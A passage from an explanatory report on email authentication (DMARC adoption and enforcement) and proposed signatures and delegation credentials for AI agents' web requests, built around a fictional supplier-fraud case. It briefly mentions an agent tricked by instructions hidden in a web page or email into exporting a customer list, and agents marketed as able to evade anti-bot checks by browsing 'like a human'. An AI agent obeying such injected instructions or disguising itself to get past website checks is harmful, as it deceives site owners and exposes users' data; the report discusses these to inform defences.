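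In the meantime, Harrow could sign each email twice, once with RSA and once with a post-quantum method. That wouldn't protect it from someone who had learned to break RSA, because a forged email with only an RSA signature would still pass. To stop such forgeries, Harrow would have to delete its RSA key from the directory. Receivers who hadn't updated their software could then no longer check Harrow's signatures and would have to rely on SPF alone.

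## Why email authentication spread and why it often goes unenforced

Harrow gains from signing its email only if receivers treat unsigned email differently. Brightwell can't do that while most honest suppliers don't sign their email, because it would lose their invoices. For years, senders and receivers each had good reason to wait for the other.

### What a missing signature shows

Suppose a share *f* of the emails that carry suppliers' names are forgeries, and no forgery has a valid signature for the name it uses. Let *h* be the share of genuine emails that arrive with a valid signature. The chance that an unsigned email is a forgery is then:

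*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*))

If 25 emails in every 1,000 are forgeries, the results are:

| Genuine emails with a valid signature | Genuine emails without one | Chance that an unsigned email is forged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 926 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 488 | 4.9% |
| 90% | 98 | 20% |
| 99% | 10 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 96% |

At 5% adoption, Brightwell can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, and if it refused unsigned email, it would lose 37 genuine messages for every forgery it stopped. At 99%, it would lose about two genuine messages for every five forgeries. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the last few honest senders start signing, so the first few gain little until then.

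DMARC can help before every sender adopts it because it works for one domain at a time. If Harrow has a `reject` policy, Brightwell can refuse email that claims to be from Harrow but fails DMARC, even if no other supplier signs its email. Refusing that email is riskier if Harrow's policy is `none`, because it could be a forgery or could come from an invoicing tool that Harrow forgot to set up.

### Who pays for a strict policy

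Suppose Harrow sends 2,000 emails a month and 1% of them fail DMARC, mostly after forwarding. A `reject` policy would block up to 20 genuine emails a month. If each lost email costs Harrow £50 in late payments and phone calls, losing all 20 would cost it £1,000. If the policy also stopped one forged request for £48,000 every two years, it would save £2,000 a month on average, leaving the two firms together £1,000 a month better off. But if Brightwell bears the loss from fraud, Harrow would be paying £1,000 a month to protect Brightwell.

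Small operators may also lack the time to find out what would go wrong if they enforced authentication. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, commented on Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026), a scan of the million most popular domains. Gmail already puts much of Kamath's email in spam folders, and he fears that a `quarantine` policy would make matters worse. Reports from other mail servers would show him whether he's right, but he hasn't set up software to read them. Berezin replied that `quarantine` is safer than it feels, except for email sent through mailing lists.

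Experts disagree about whether everyone should aim for `reject`. Länge and colleagues recommend it to all domain owners, with reports switched on. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (ed. Herr, 2026), the revised DMARC standard, advises against `reject` for general-purpose email domains because their users may post to mailing lists. It also forbids receivers from refusing an email solely because the domain has a `reject` policy. Harrow could follow both recommendations by sending invoices from a separate subdomain with a `reject` policy, since an invoicing agent doesn't need to post to mailing lists.

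### Governments, then Google and Microsoft

Länge and colleagues note that studies before 2019 found DMARC records on fewer than 5% of domains. *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* (Tatang, Zettl and Holz, 2021) put the figure at about 11% by May 2020. Around 70% of those records had a policy of `none`.

US and British government domains were well ahead because their governments had ordered them to adopt DMARC. In October 2017, the US government gave its civilian agencies a year to adopt DMARC's `reject` policy. The share of those agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to more than 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

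Google could pressure other senders to authenticate their email because most businesses need Gmail to accept it. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication on email to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. It also announces stricter rules, starting in February 2024, for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo introduced similar rules.

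Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires these bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM, and at least one must match the domain in the From address. They must also publish a DMARC record, but a policy of `none` is enough. Google also tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, so it combines authentication with reputation, much as Wong proposed in 2005.

Microsoft began applying similar rules to its consumer service, Outlook.com, on 5 May 2025. It sent failing messages to the junk folder at first and planned to reject them later. Gmail stepped up its enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

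Google penalizes bulk senders more heavily for failing authentication than for having no DMARC record. It may reject their messages or put them in spam if they fail SPF or DKIM, or if neither matches the From address. Its table of penalties says only that senders without a DMARC record lose help with delivery problems, although Google also has an error code for slowing down their mail. Microsoft recommends a DMARC policy of `reject`, according to Länge and colleagues, but the sample record in Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* is `v=DMARC1; p=none`.

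Google's rules cover only email sent to personal accounts. If Brightwell's accounts department uses Google Workspace, the paid service for organisations, the rules don't apply to the invoices it receives.

### What Google's figures measure

Google later reported that Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages under the new rules, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, cites these figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

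These numbers don't measure fraud, because the count of unauthenticated messages falls when forgers give up, but also when a shop starts signing its newsletter or a spammer starts signing advertisements. The 265 billion total also equals only about eighteen days of the unwanted email that Gmail was blocking in 2023, at nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same messages, about 143 billion unauthenticated ones still arrived.

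The figures are better evidence that honest senders had started authenticating, since bulk senders had a strong reason to comply. A missing signature is therefore probably a stronger warning sign than it was in 2023, and Gmail can refuse unsigned bulk email with less risk of blocking messages people want.

### Records that change nothing

Berezin's scan on 18 July 2026 found DMARC records on 458,467 of the top million domains. Only 46.9% of them enforced a policy, meaning that the owner asked receivers to quarantine or reject every failing message. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was `v=DMARC1; p=none;`. Another 32,682 domains had the same record without the final semicolon. Together these make up about one in five DMARC records. With them, receivers take no action and the owner gets no reports, so their only effect is to meet a requirement to have a DMARC record.

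Other scans in 2026 produced quite different figures:

| Scan | Domains examined | Publish DMARC | Publishers that enforce | All domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard, August | 99,310 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37% |
| Berezin, July | About 1 million | 46% | 46.9% | 22% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% | 23% |
| DMARCguard, February | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 13% |

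Popularity explains much of the difference. In Chenard's *The State of DMARC 2026*, 83.4% of publishers among the thousand most popular domains enforced a policy, compared with 57.4% between ranks 90,000 and 100,000. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) extended much further down the same kind of ranking and found even lower figures. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) doesn't fit the pattern, since it found more publishers in a larger sample than Berezin did. It ranked domains by visitor traffic, so the two lists may contain rather different sites.

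The definition of enforcement matters less. DMARC's former `pct` setting let domain owners apply a policy to only some failing messages. Chenard counts domains that used it this way as enforcing and Berezin doesn't, but excluding them would lower Chenard's figure only from 64.0% to 61.3%. The choice of denominator matters more, because many popular websites don't handle email at all. Among the domains in Chenard's scan that receive email, 74.1% published DMARC.

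Large companies do much better than these averages. EasyDMARC found DMARC records at 95% of the Fortune 500, with more than 80% enforcing. People who mostly get email from big companies are therefore better protected than a count of domains suggests. A pump-parts maker like Harrow is more likely to be far down the list, where few domains enforce DMARC.

### Eight months of policy changes

It takes repeated scans to tell whether domain owners who publish `none` later move to a stricter policy. Länge and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, checked the same 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. The share with the strongest setup, which applies `reject` to the domain and its subdomains and turns on reports, rose from 13.1% to 14.8%.

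Of the 100,000 domains, 89.3% kept the same setup throughout, including those that never had a DMARC record. Of the 4,069 that began without a record and added one, 63% started with no effective protection, and about half of those didn't ask for reports either. Only 12% went straight to the strongest setup. Domains that reached the strongest setup usually started with a policy of `none` and asked for reports, and many then used `quarantine` for a time.

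Some domain owners started enforcing DMARC and then stopped. The researchers saw 185 domains go from no DMARC record to `quarantine` with reports and back to no record, and another 159 do the same with `reject`. They suspect the owners reversed course because too much genuine email was failing, but they didn't ask them. Some of these records may not have disappeared, because the study counted any domain it couldn't reach as having no DMARC. That can't explain the 80 domains that went from `none` to `quarantine` and back to `none`.

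A few owners tried to set a strict policy but mistyped it. The 625 invalid records in April included policies such as "quarantinei" and "reject/quarantine". The most common mistake in reporting addresses was leaving out "mailto:".

### Does enforcement reduce fraud?

A fraudster can switch from Harrow's exact domain to a lookalike, so enforcement reduces fraud only if some fraudsters don't switch or some receivers notice the difference.

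The available figures don't show how often that happens. The studies by Länge et al. and Tatang et al. are independent of the industry, but they measured DNS records, not fraud. Valimail warns that criminals look for domains with a policy of `none`, but it doesn't say how many such domains have been attacked. Chenard, whose company Palisade also sells email security, describes a missing policy as exposure, not proof of abuse.

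Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gives one figure closer to actual harm. Users reported 35% fewer scams reaching their inboxes in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits new Gmail security features in general, so it is unclear how much authentication contributed.

Business email fraud still cost victims $2.77 billion in 2024, or about $129,000 for each of 21,442 complaints, according to FBI figures cited by DMARCguard. The total includes cases that DMARC can't prevent, such as payment requests sent from hijacked mailboxes, and nobody knows what it would have been without Google's rules. A better test would track similar firms that do and don't move to `reject`, and count both exact forgeries and lookalikes aimed at their customers. If lookalikes rose by as much as exact forgeries fell, enforcement would have changed the fraudsters' method without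 preventing losses.

### Two large providers and many small senders

Google and Microsoft can set rules for senders because so many people use their mailboxes, and their share of business email is growing. In Berezin's July scan, Google Workspace received email for 21.8% of the domains that accept email, and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%. The next named provider, Proofpoint, had 1.9%. The share of domains that run their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%.

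This trend predates the rules of 2024 and 2025. Jukka Ruohonen, another commenter on Berezin's article, had found about a quarter of popular domains using Google or Microsoft in 2019, although he counted them slightly differently. The rules may have sped up the trend, since a small firm that struggles with SPF and DKIM can pay either company to handle its email. In *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026), 89.4% of Microsoft 365 domains and 80.6% of Google Workspace domains published DMARC, after adjustment for popularity. Chenard warns that this doesn't show the provider made the difference. Firms that buy a large provider's service may have more technical help.

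People also disagree about how worrying the concentration is. *The State of Email Infrastructure* (2026), using January data, put the two companies' combined share at 37.94% and concluded that it was wrong to call them a duopoly, because most domains were elsewhere. By July the share was 38.6%, and Berezin was asking when dependence on two companies becomes a risk to the whole email system. An outage or a filtering mistake at either one would now affect many firms at once.

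Providers sometimes filter legitimate email by mistake, or at least senders believe they do. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), a business complained that Outlook.com was blocking its messages for failing authentication although they passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. We can't tell from one complaint how common such errors are. But a sender in that position can't move its customers to another email provider, so it has to persuade Microsoft to let its messages through.

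### Predictions for other kinds of signature

Email's history suggests several claims that designers of other signatures, including those for AI agents, could test.

One claim is that *large receivers drive adoption*. In EasyDMARC's sample, the share of domains publishing DMARC rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025, and Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. Microsoft's rule had no such visible effect. Länge and colleagues were scanning 100,000 domains when it took effect in May 2025, and adoption among them kept rising at a steady rate. The first large receiver to set a rule may matter much more than the second, because senders who have complied once have little left to do. If large receivers do drive adoption, it should have risen much more in 2024 among domains sending just over 5,000 messages a day to Gmail than among those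 sending just under.

Another claim is that domain owners do only what the rules require. US government and university domains offer a rough comparison. DMARCguard found DMARC on 76.4% of .gov domains and 84.0% of .edu domains, but about 43% of the .gov domains with DMARC used `reject`, compared with 21% of the .edu ones. The US government had ordered federal agencies to use `reject`, but not universities. Universities also forward a lot of email to former students, which makes `reject` riskier for them, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

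EasyDMARC's counts support only a weaker version of this claim, that the rules brought in many owners who did the minimum but also a good number who went further without being required to. The share of publishers that enforce barely changed between 2023 and 2026, from 44.5% to 43.9%, while the number of publishers grew by 79%. That share would have dropped sharply if all the new publishers had stopped at the minimum. However, the share that asked for reports, which no large provider requires, fell from 66% to 59% over the same period.

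The last claim is that *reporting helps senders move to enforcement*, because reports show Harrow which of its genuine emails would go missing. In Chenard's scan, 69.6% of publishers that collected reports enforced a policy, compared with 42.1% of those that didn't. The scan can't show whether reporting or enforcement came first, but the Karlsruhe data can, because it follows domains over time. Of the 19,625 domains that began with reports and no effective protection, at least 10% moved to `quarantine` or `reject` within eight months. Of the 8,508 that began with neither reports nor effective protection, about 3% did, counting only the most common sequences of changes.

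Domain owners who ask for reports may care more about security, and might have started enforcing without them. An email provider could test whether reports make a difference by turning them on, with a readable summary, for a random half of its customers who have a policy of `none`. If reports lead owners to enforce, a larger share of that group than of the other half should be enforcing a year later.

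## Signed requests from AI agents

An agent that books a flight or fills in a form sends requests to a website, and email authentication doesn't cover those. *Web Bot Auth* is a proposed way for agents to sign them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes the current version. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it in September 2026. It is still a draft and may change.

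Suppliers update their details on Brightwell's website, and Harrow's invoicing agent visits it to enter a new bank account. Ledgerline runs the agent, so Ledgerline holds the key and signs the request.

### Names and address lists

Most websites still recognise agents by internet address or by the user-agent string, in which a program gives its own name. The string is easy to copy, and websites also use it to decide which version of a page to send. An agent that drives a Chrome browser may therefore need to call itself Chrome to get pages that display properly. When the programmer Simon Willison looked at a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, the string contained Chrome's name, and only the signature headers showed that the request came from ChatGPT.

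Address lists are harder to get past, and they exposed every forged crawler that GreyNoise checked. But a small operator such as Ledgerline probably rents its servers from a cloud company, whose other customers use addresses from the same range. Meunier and Major note that a private block of addresses is expensive and may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. Ledgerline could instead agree on a password with every website its agents visit, but that would be impractical for more than a few sites.

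### One signed request, field by field

The request from Harrow's agent might look like this, with the long codes shortened and one header split over several lines:

```
POST /suppliers/harrow/bank-details HTTP/1.1
Host: portal.brightwell.example
User-Agent: LedgerlineAgent/2.1
Content-Digest: sha-256=:pX3v…:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://ledgerline.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
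    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796472300;
    nonce="k8Tq…";keyid="Zr4w…";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Jm9c…:
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST` and the path after it | The agent is submitting something to Harrow's bank details page |
| `Host` | The website that should receive the request |
| `User-Agent` | The agent's self-declared name, which this signature doesn't cover |
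| `Content-Digest` | A hash of the request's contents, including the new account number |
| `Signature-Agent` | The site where the operator publishes its public keys |
| The list in brackets | The parts that the signature covers: the method (`POST`), website, path, hash and operator's site |
| `created` and `expires` | Noon on 5 December 2026 and five minutes later, counted in seconds since 1970 |
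| `nonce` | A code for one use only, so that Brightwell can spot a repeat |
| `keyid` | A hash that identifies which of Ledgerline's keys to use |
| `tag` | A label for Web Bot Auth signatures |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

Brightwell's server takes the site named in `Signature-Agent` and adds a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. It downloads the file at that address, which lists Ledgerline's current public keys, and keeps a copy for later requests. It then finds the key that matches `keyid`, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the time limit.

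Checking a signature adds little delay. The system Chowdhury (2026) built in *terms.txt* checks signatures, permissions and payments, and together these checks added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. Brightwell still has to limit which addresses its server will fetch, because an attacker can put any address in `Signature-Agent`, including one inside Brightwell's own network.

The draft requires less than this example includes. A signature must cover the website and the operator's site and state its creation and expiry times, the key and the tag. It can also cover the request's method, path and contents and include a nonce. The ChatGPT request that Willison examined covered the method and path, included a nonce and expired after an hour.

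A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at ledgerline.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that a signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Brightwell must already know that ledgerline.example belongs to a real invoicing company. And if Ledgerline uses one key for all its customers, the signature doesn't show that this agent works for Harrow.

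### A copied name, a replayed request and a stolen key

An imitator can copy Ledgerline's name into `Signature-Agent` and sign the request with its own key. Brightwell's server won't find that key in Ledgerline's directory, so it can't attribute the request to Ledgerline.

This protection fails if the server looks up stored keys only by `keyid`, a mistake a programmer could easily make. The imitator could first send an honest request under its own domain, so that Brightwell's server stores its key. It could then send a request that names Ledgerline but is signed with its own key, and the server would accept it. Ledgerline couldn't detect this, because the server wouldn't consult Ledgerline's directory. The draft therefore requires servers to store each key together with the address it came from.

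Someone who obtains a signed request, perhaps from a server's log, can *replay* it. If the signature covers only the website and the operator's site, the attacker can attach it to any other request to the same website until it expires. A signature that Ledgerline made for reading Brightwell's opening hours could be attached to a request to change a bank account. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is still long enough for this attack. With the signature in the example above, an attacker could only repeat the identical request, and only within five minutes. Brightwell would reject the repeat if it keeps a record of nonces, and the signature would not work at any other website.

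A thief who steals Ledgerline's key can sign new requests to any website. Ledgerline can delete the key from its directory, but the draft provides no way to warn websites. A website that refreshes its copy of the directory once a day may accept the stolen key for another day, in addition to the time Ledgerline took to notice the theft.

| What the imitator does | Check of the user-agent string | Check of the address list | Check of the signature |
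|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's name | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Rents a server in an address range on the list | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Replays a signed request from elsewhere | Passes | Fails | Can pass until it expires |
| Steals the key and uses it elsewhere | Passes | Fails | Passes until receivers drop the key |

Checking both the address and the signature would stop a thief who has the key but can't send requests from Ledgerline's servers. Neither check stops someone who registers ledger-line.example and signs requests under that name.

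### What an agent card proves

An *agent card* is a file in which an operator describes its agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card format for agents that sign their requests. Almost every field is optional, and a receiver can check some fields much better than others.

| Statement in the card | What the receiver can check |
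|---|---|
| The card's own web address | Whether it matches the address where the receiver found the card |
| Public keys | Whether they verify the agent's requests |
| User-agent string and internet addresses | Whether the agent's requests match them |
| Expected number of requests and pages visited | Whether the agent's behaviour matches, once it has visited |
| Compliance with robots.txt, the file that asks crawlers to avoid certain pages | Whether the agent breaks the rules on the receiver's own site |
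| Name, logo and contact details | Nothing in the card proves them, although the receiver can write to the contact address |
| Purpose, and whether a user started the visit | Nothing, in most cases |

Northgate could publish a card with Harrow's logo and sign the card with its own valid key. The signature would show that the key's holder made the card, but the logo would be no more reliable than the display name on an email.

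Signing is more useful when a card or list of keys reaches the receiver through someone else. Guerreiro and colleagues envisage registries, lists of agents that any organisation could publish, and warn that a dishonest operator may enter another operator's details. A signed list of keys includes the name of the website that served it, so another firm can't republish Ledgerline's keys under its own domain and take credit for Ledgerline's good behaviour. If Brightwell downloads the list directly from Ledgerline's site, the encrypted connection already shows where it came from, and the signature adds only proof that Ledgerline has the matching secret keys.

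Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find and work with one another, also uses signatures. Otsuka and colleagues found that the signatures protect the signed information from alteration but that A2A leaves identity and authorisation to other systems.

Chowdhury suggests that agents sign a statement of purpose with each request. The statement could still be false, but the signature would give the publisher evidence. If an operator promised to quote only short extracts and then reproduced whole articles, the publisher could prove that the operator had made that promise.

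### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI signs all requests from the browser that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, according to *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, an OpenAI help page for website owners. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically check these signatures for the websites they serve, according to the page. OpenAI also encourages some sites to let its verified agents sign in and check out.

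Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, its name for agents that run on its own servers, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. The page advises websites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings too. Google's *Changelog* dates these instructions to 4 May 2026, about six weeks after Google introduced the Google-Agent name.

There are secondhand reports of other adopters. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, as signing requests by default. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify lets signed agents make more requests than unsigned ones. CHEQ also says Google began signing requests from its "bots and crawlers" in June, but Google itself reports an earlier start and narrower use.

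Some websites check signatures themselves. The ticket seller SeatGeek built a check for ChatGPT's requests and published a list of mistakes to avoid, such as adding a second pair of quotation marks around the operator's site. Chowdhury found that an example in the draft leaves out quotation marks that the signature needs. A single misplaced character makes a genuine signature fail, so some legitimate agents will probably be rejected while programmers are still learning the format.

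Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much agent traffic is signed. Staufer and colleagues counted products and found that one agent in 30, ChatGPT, signed its requests, but ChatGPT could account for far more or far less than a thirtieth of the traffic. Lumar calls signing "still niche on the open web". Cloudflare and Akamai could measure the share, since they already check signatures for many websites.

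### What a missing signature shows

A missing signature is a reason to doubt a visitor that uses the name of an agent known to sign its requests. Meunier and Major argue that a receiver learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, which is too broad for this case. Their argument is reasonable for web traffic as a whole, because people using ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either.

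Suppose a website gets 1,000 genuine visits and 100 forged ones under the same agent's name. If the agent's operator signs every request and one signature gets lost, 101 visits arrive unsigned and 99% of them are forged. If the operator signs only half of its requests, 600 visits arrive unsigned and 17% are forged. A website can therefore be much stricter with unsigned visits that claim to come from ChatGPT's cloud browser than with those that claim to come from Google-Agent.

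Neither Web Bot Auth draft lets an operator declare that it signs every request and that websites should refuse unsigned requests made in its name. OpenAI therefore has to explain its practice on a help page, and each website or security company has to write its own rule. Email senders can make this kind of declaration with a DMARC policy of `reject`, and a field in the agent card could do the same for agents.

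### Who could require signatures

Email authentication spread when Google could refuse unauthenticated mail to Gmail users. No single website has that much power over agents, but *content networks* such as Cloudflare and Akamai come close, because they handle traffic for many websites and filter out unwanted visitors. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare.

Cloudflare already sets defaults for those sites. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would block agents on pages with advertisements for every newly added domain, unless the owner chose otherwise. By default, Cloudflare blocks bots it hasn't verified. To become verified, an operator must show that it describes itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Lee and Becker don't require a signature, though Cloudflare could.

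A large shop could also require signatures, but it would lose sales from honest agents that don't sign yet. It can limit those losses by asking for signatures only where a false identity would do real damage. The draft lets a website refuse a request and ask the agent to resend it with a signature. Brightwell could let any program read its delivery instructions and demand a signature only for changes to bank details. In Chowdhury's system, too, agents that don't sign can read public pages but can't access paid or subscriber content.

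At first, rewarding signed requests may work better than refusing unsigned ones. Higher request limits, such as those CHEQ describes at Shopify, give an operator a reason to sign even if hardly anyone else does. Early signers of email had few such incentives.

For some honest operators, however, signing could mean less access. When DataDome tested sites with a forged ChatGPT-style name, about 80 of every 100 let it through. An operator whose unsigned agents do equally well benefits from signing only if more than 80 of every 100 sites would admit them under their real name. If many sites block all agents that identify themselves, the operator does better by letting its agent pass for a person. Lee and Becker want a web where honesty brings more access, but Cloudflare's new default works against that on pages with advertisements, because it blocks agents that identify themselves and admits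 those that successfully imitate an ordinary Chrome user.

### Malicious operators will sign too

Spammers adopted email authentication early, and malicious operators can adopt Web Bot Auth just as easily. They need a domain name, a pair of keys and a small file on a web server. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing prevents an operator from abandoning one address and starting again at another.

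Even modest uses of the signature, such as rate limits, are weaker because one person can register many domains. If a website allowed every unfamiliar operator 100 requests an hour, someone with 500 domains could make 50,000 an hour. At £5 each, the domains would cost £2,500.

Lee and Becker expect the threat of losing verified status across Cloudflare's network to keep operators honest. That threat is serious for OpenAI, which has millions of users who would notice if its agents stopped working, but it means little to an operator who recently registered a domain and never had verified status.

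A fraudster can also become a respected operator's customer and use its signature without stealing its key. Anyone who subscribes to ChatGPT can direct its cloud browser, and OpenAI signs the browser's requests without vouching for the subscriber. This would be slow for attackers who try stolen passwords in bulk, and OpenAI could close their accounts. But a fraudster who needs only one convincing visit might find the subscription worthwhile.

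Cloudflare is testing a partial remedy for platforms that serve many customers. The platform adds a header called `Forwarded` that identifies the company behind each request, so Ledgerline's requests could include `Forwarded: for="harrow"`. Brightwell could then treat Harrow's agent differently from other Ledgerline customers' agents. But Brightwell would have to trust Ledgerline to identify its customers correctly, and a fraudster who had opened a Ledgerline account in Harrow's name would get the same header.

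Web Bot Auth relies on RSA and elliptic curves, as email signatures do, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 without disclosing details leave the same uncertainty about its security.

### Agents in the user's own browser

The comparison with email fails most clearly when an agent works inside its user's browser. An email normally leaves through the sender's mail server, which can sign it whether a person or an agent wrote it. A browser's request goes straight from the user's computer to the website. It comes from the user's home IP address, and the user may already be logged in.

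The operator could put a signing key in the browser, but it would be hard to protect. If every user's copy contained the same key, any user could extract it and sign anything in the operator's name. If each user had a separate key, websites could use it to track that person, which is why Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals.

An agent in a browser also doesn't need to imitate another agent. Unlike a forged email, which has to show some sender's address, it can look like one more person using Chrome. Some developers advertise this ability. Staufer and colleagues found that BrowserUse promoted its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

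Signatures are most useful for agents that run on their operators' servers. To spot an unsigned agent in someone's browser, a website has to rely on traits such as mouse movements, which a developer can change.

### Should websites decide which agents get in?

Website owners have practical reasons to want to know who is visiting. Lee and Becker argue that a page with advertisements is meant for people, and that an agent reading it for someone may cost the owner the income that paid for the page. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare figures showing that in mid-2026, Google's crawlers fetched about five pages for every visitor Google sent to a website, while OpenAI's fetched several hundred for every visitor OpenAI sent. The figures miss some visits from phone apps, and they come from a company that sells tools for blocking crawlers. They also describe crawlers more than agents that carry out tasks for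 people, such as shopping agents, which may still bring a shop a sale.

A content network can also bargain on behalf of sites too small to do it alone. Lee and Becker point out that a small site may have to accept AI training on its pages or disappear from search results, because some companies use the same crawler for training and search. Under Cloudflare's new rules, a customer that blocks training also blocks Googlebot until Google uses separate crawlers for the two purposes. One small site that blocked Googlebot would only hurt itself, but Google has more reason to respond if many sites block it together.

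Chowdhury objects that a single company's default now sets the initial access terms for a large share of new websites. A site's owner can change the setting, but only through Cloudflare. A publisher that runs its own server has little more than a text file of requests it cannot enforce. He proposes an open format for access terms that any web server could enforce, using Web Bot Auth to identify visitors.

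*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that websites should limit how fast agents make requests instead of blocking them. Agents would state who they are, whom they represent and what they want. Unless these statements were signed, imitators could copy them as easily as a user-agent string. Naming the person could also expose what that person was shopping for or which illness they were reading about.

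Lee and Becker worry that their system may work only for users "who can afford to be identifiable". Cloudflare accepts part of the privacy argument and, in *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, supports anonymous credentials, which would let visitors prove something about themselves without giving a name. According to the same page, Cloudflare approves verified bots manually.

Cloudflare gets this power from deciding which names to accept, not from the signature itself. Any operator can publish a key and start signing without asking anyone, but new names are so easy to create that websites have a reason to rely on lists of approved operators, and most will probably use a list that someone else maintains. The critics' concern is therefore justified even though the standard is open. Independent registries and a published appeals process would help honest newcomers more than changes to the signature format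 would.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Courts have begun to consider whether a website can legally keep an agent out. The AI company Perplexity offers a tool that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reports that a US court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon's site in March 2026.

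On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban. It thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. It added that a ban would reduce consumer choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

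Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*) and called the tool "uniquely reckless". In the latest reported ruling, on 10 September, the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. The court was deciding whether a temporary ban should stand while the case continues, and it considered Amazon's chances of winning under hacking laws. Lifting the ban on Perplexity also doesn't require Amazon to let the tool in.

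If websites can rely less on hacking law, they have more reason to block agents by technical means, and a signature makes it easy to block a particular agent. Operators in Perplexity's position would then have little reason to sign their requests. The court's reasoning also makes the user more important than the operator. A signature from Perplexity would show Amazon whose software was visiting, but not whether the customer had asked it to buy anything.

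## Proof that a person or firm authorised the agent

A valid signature from Ledgerline doesn't show that anyone at Harrow wanted the new bank account. That authorisation has to come from Harrow. Harrow, as the principal, can give it in a *delegation credential*, a signed description of what the agent may do and until when.

### Agents that log in as their users

Giving the agent a password is easier. Suppose Harrow's finance director lets the agent use her login for Brightwell's supplier website. When the bank details change, Brightwell's records show her name, whether she typed the number herself, the agent typed it on her instructions, or the agent followed a stranger's instructions hidden in an email. If she later denies making the change, neither firm can tell what happened.

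*OAuth*, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, lets the agent use an *access token* instead of the director's password. The director signs in herself, reads what the agent is asking for and agrees. The agent then receives the token, a string of characters that works only for those tasks, and she can cancel it without changing her password.

If an agent's token names only the user, the records don't show that an agent acted for her. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a web page tricks into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. The company's security log shows a real employee running a permitted export. Shared API keys are worse because they may not even identify the employee. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations use shared keys for their agents.

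Agents that work inside a user's browser inherit the user's login, even if nobody planned it. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, therefore advises organisations to treat a logged-in session as evidence that the sender controls the account, but not as proof that a person is at the keyboard.

### Naming both the person and the agent

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) sets out the OpenID Foundation's case for credentials that name both the user and the agent, and points to an existing method.

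*OAuth token exchange*, which became a standard in January 2020, works as follows. Harrow's agent holds a token that represents the finance director and another that represents itself. It sends both to Harrow's authorisation server, the computer that issues tokens for the firm. The server checks that this agent may act for her and returns a new token with two fields:

```
"sub": "finance-director@harrowvalves.example",
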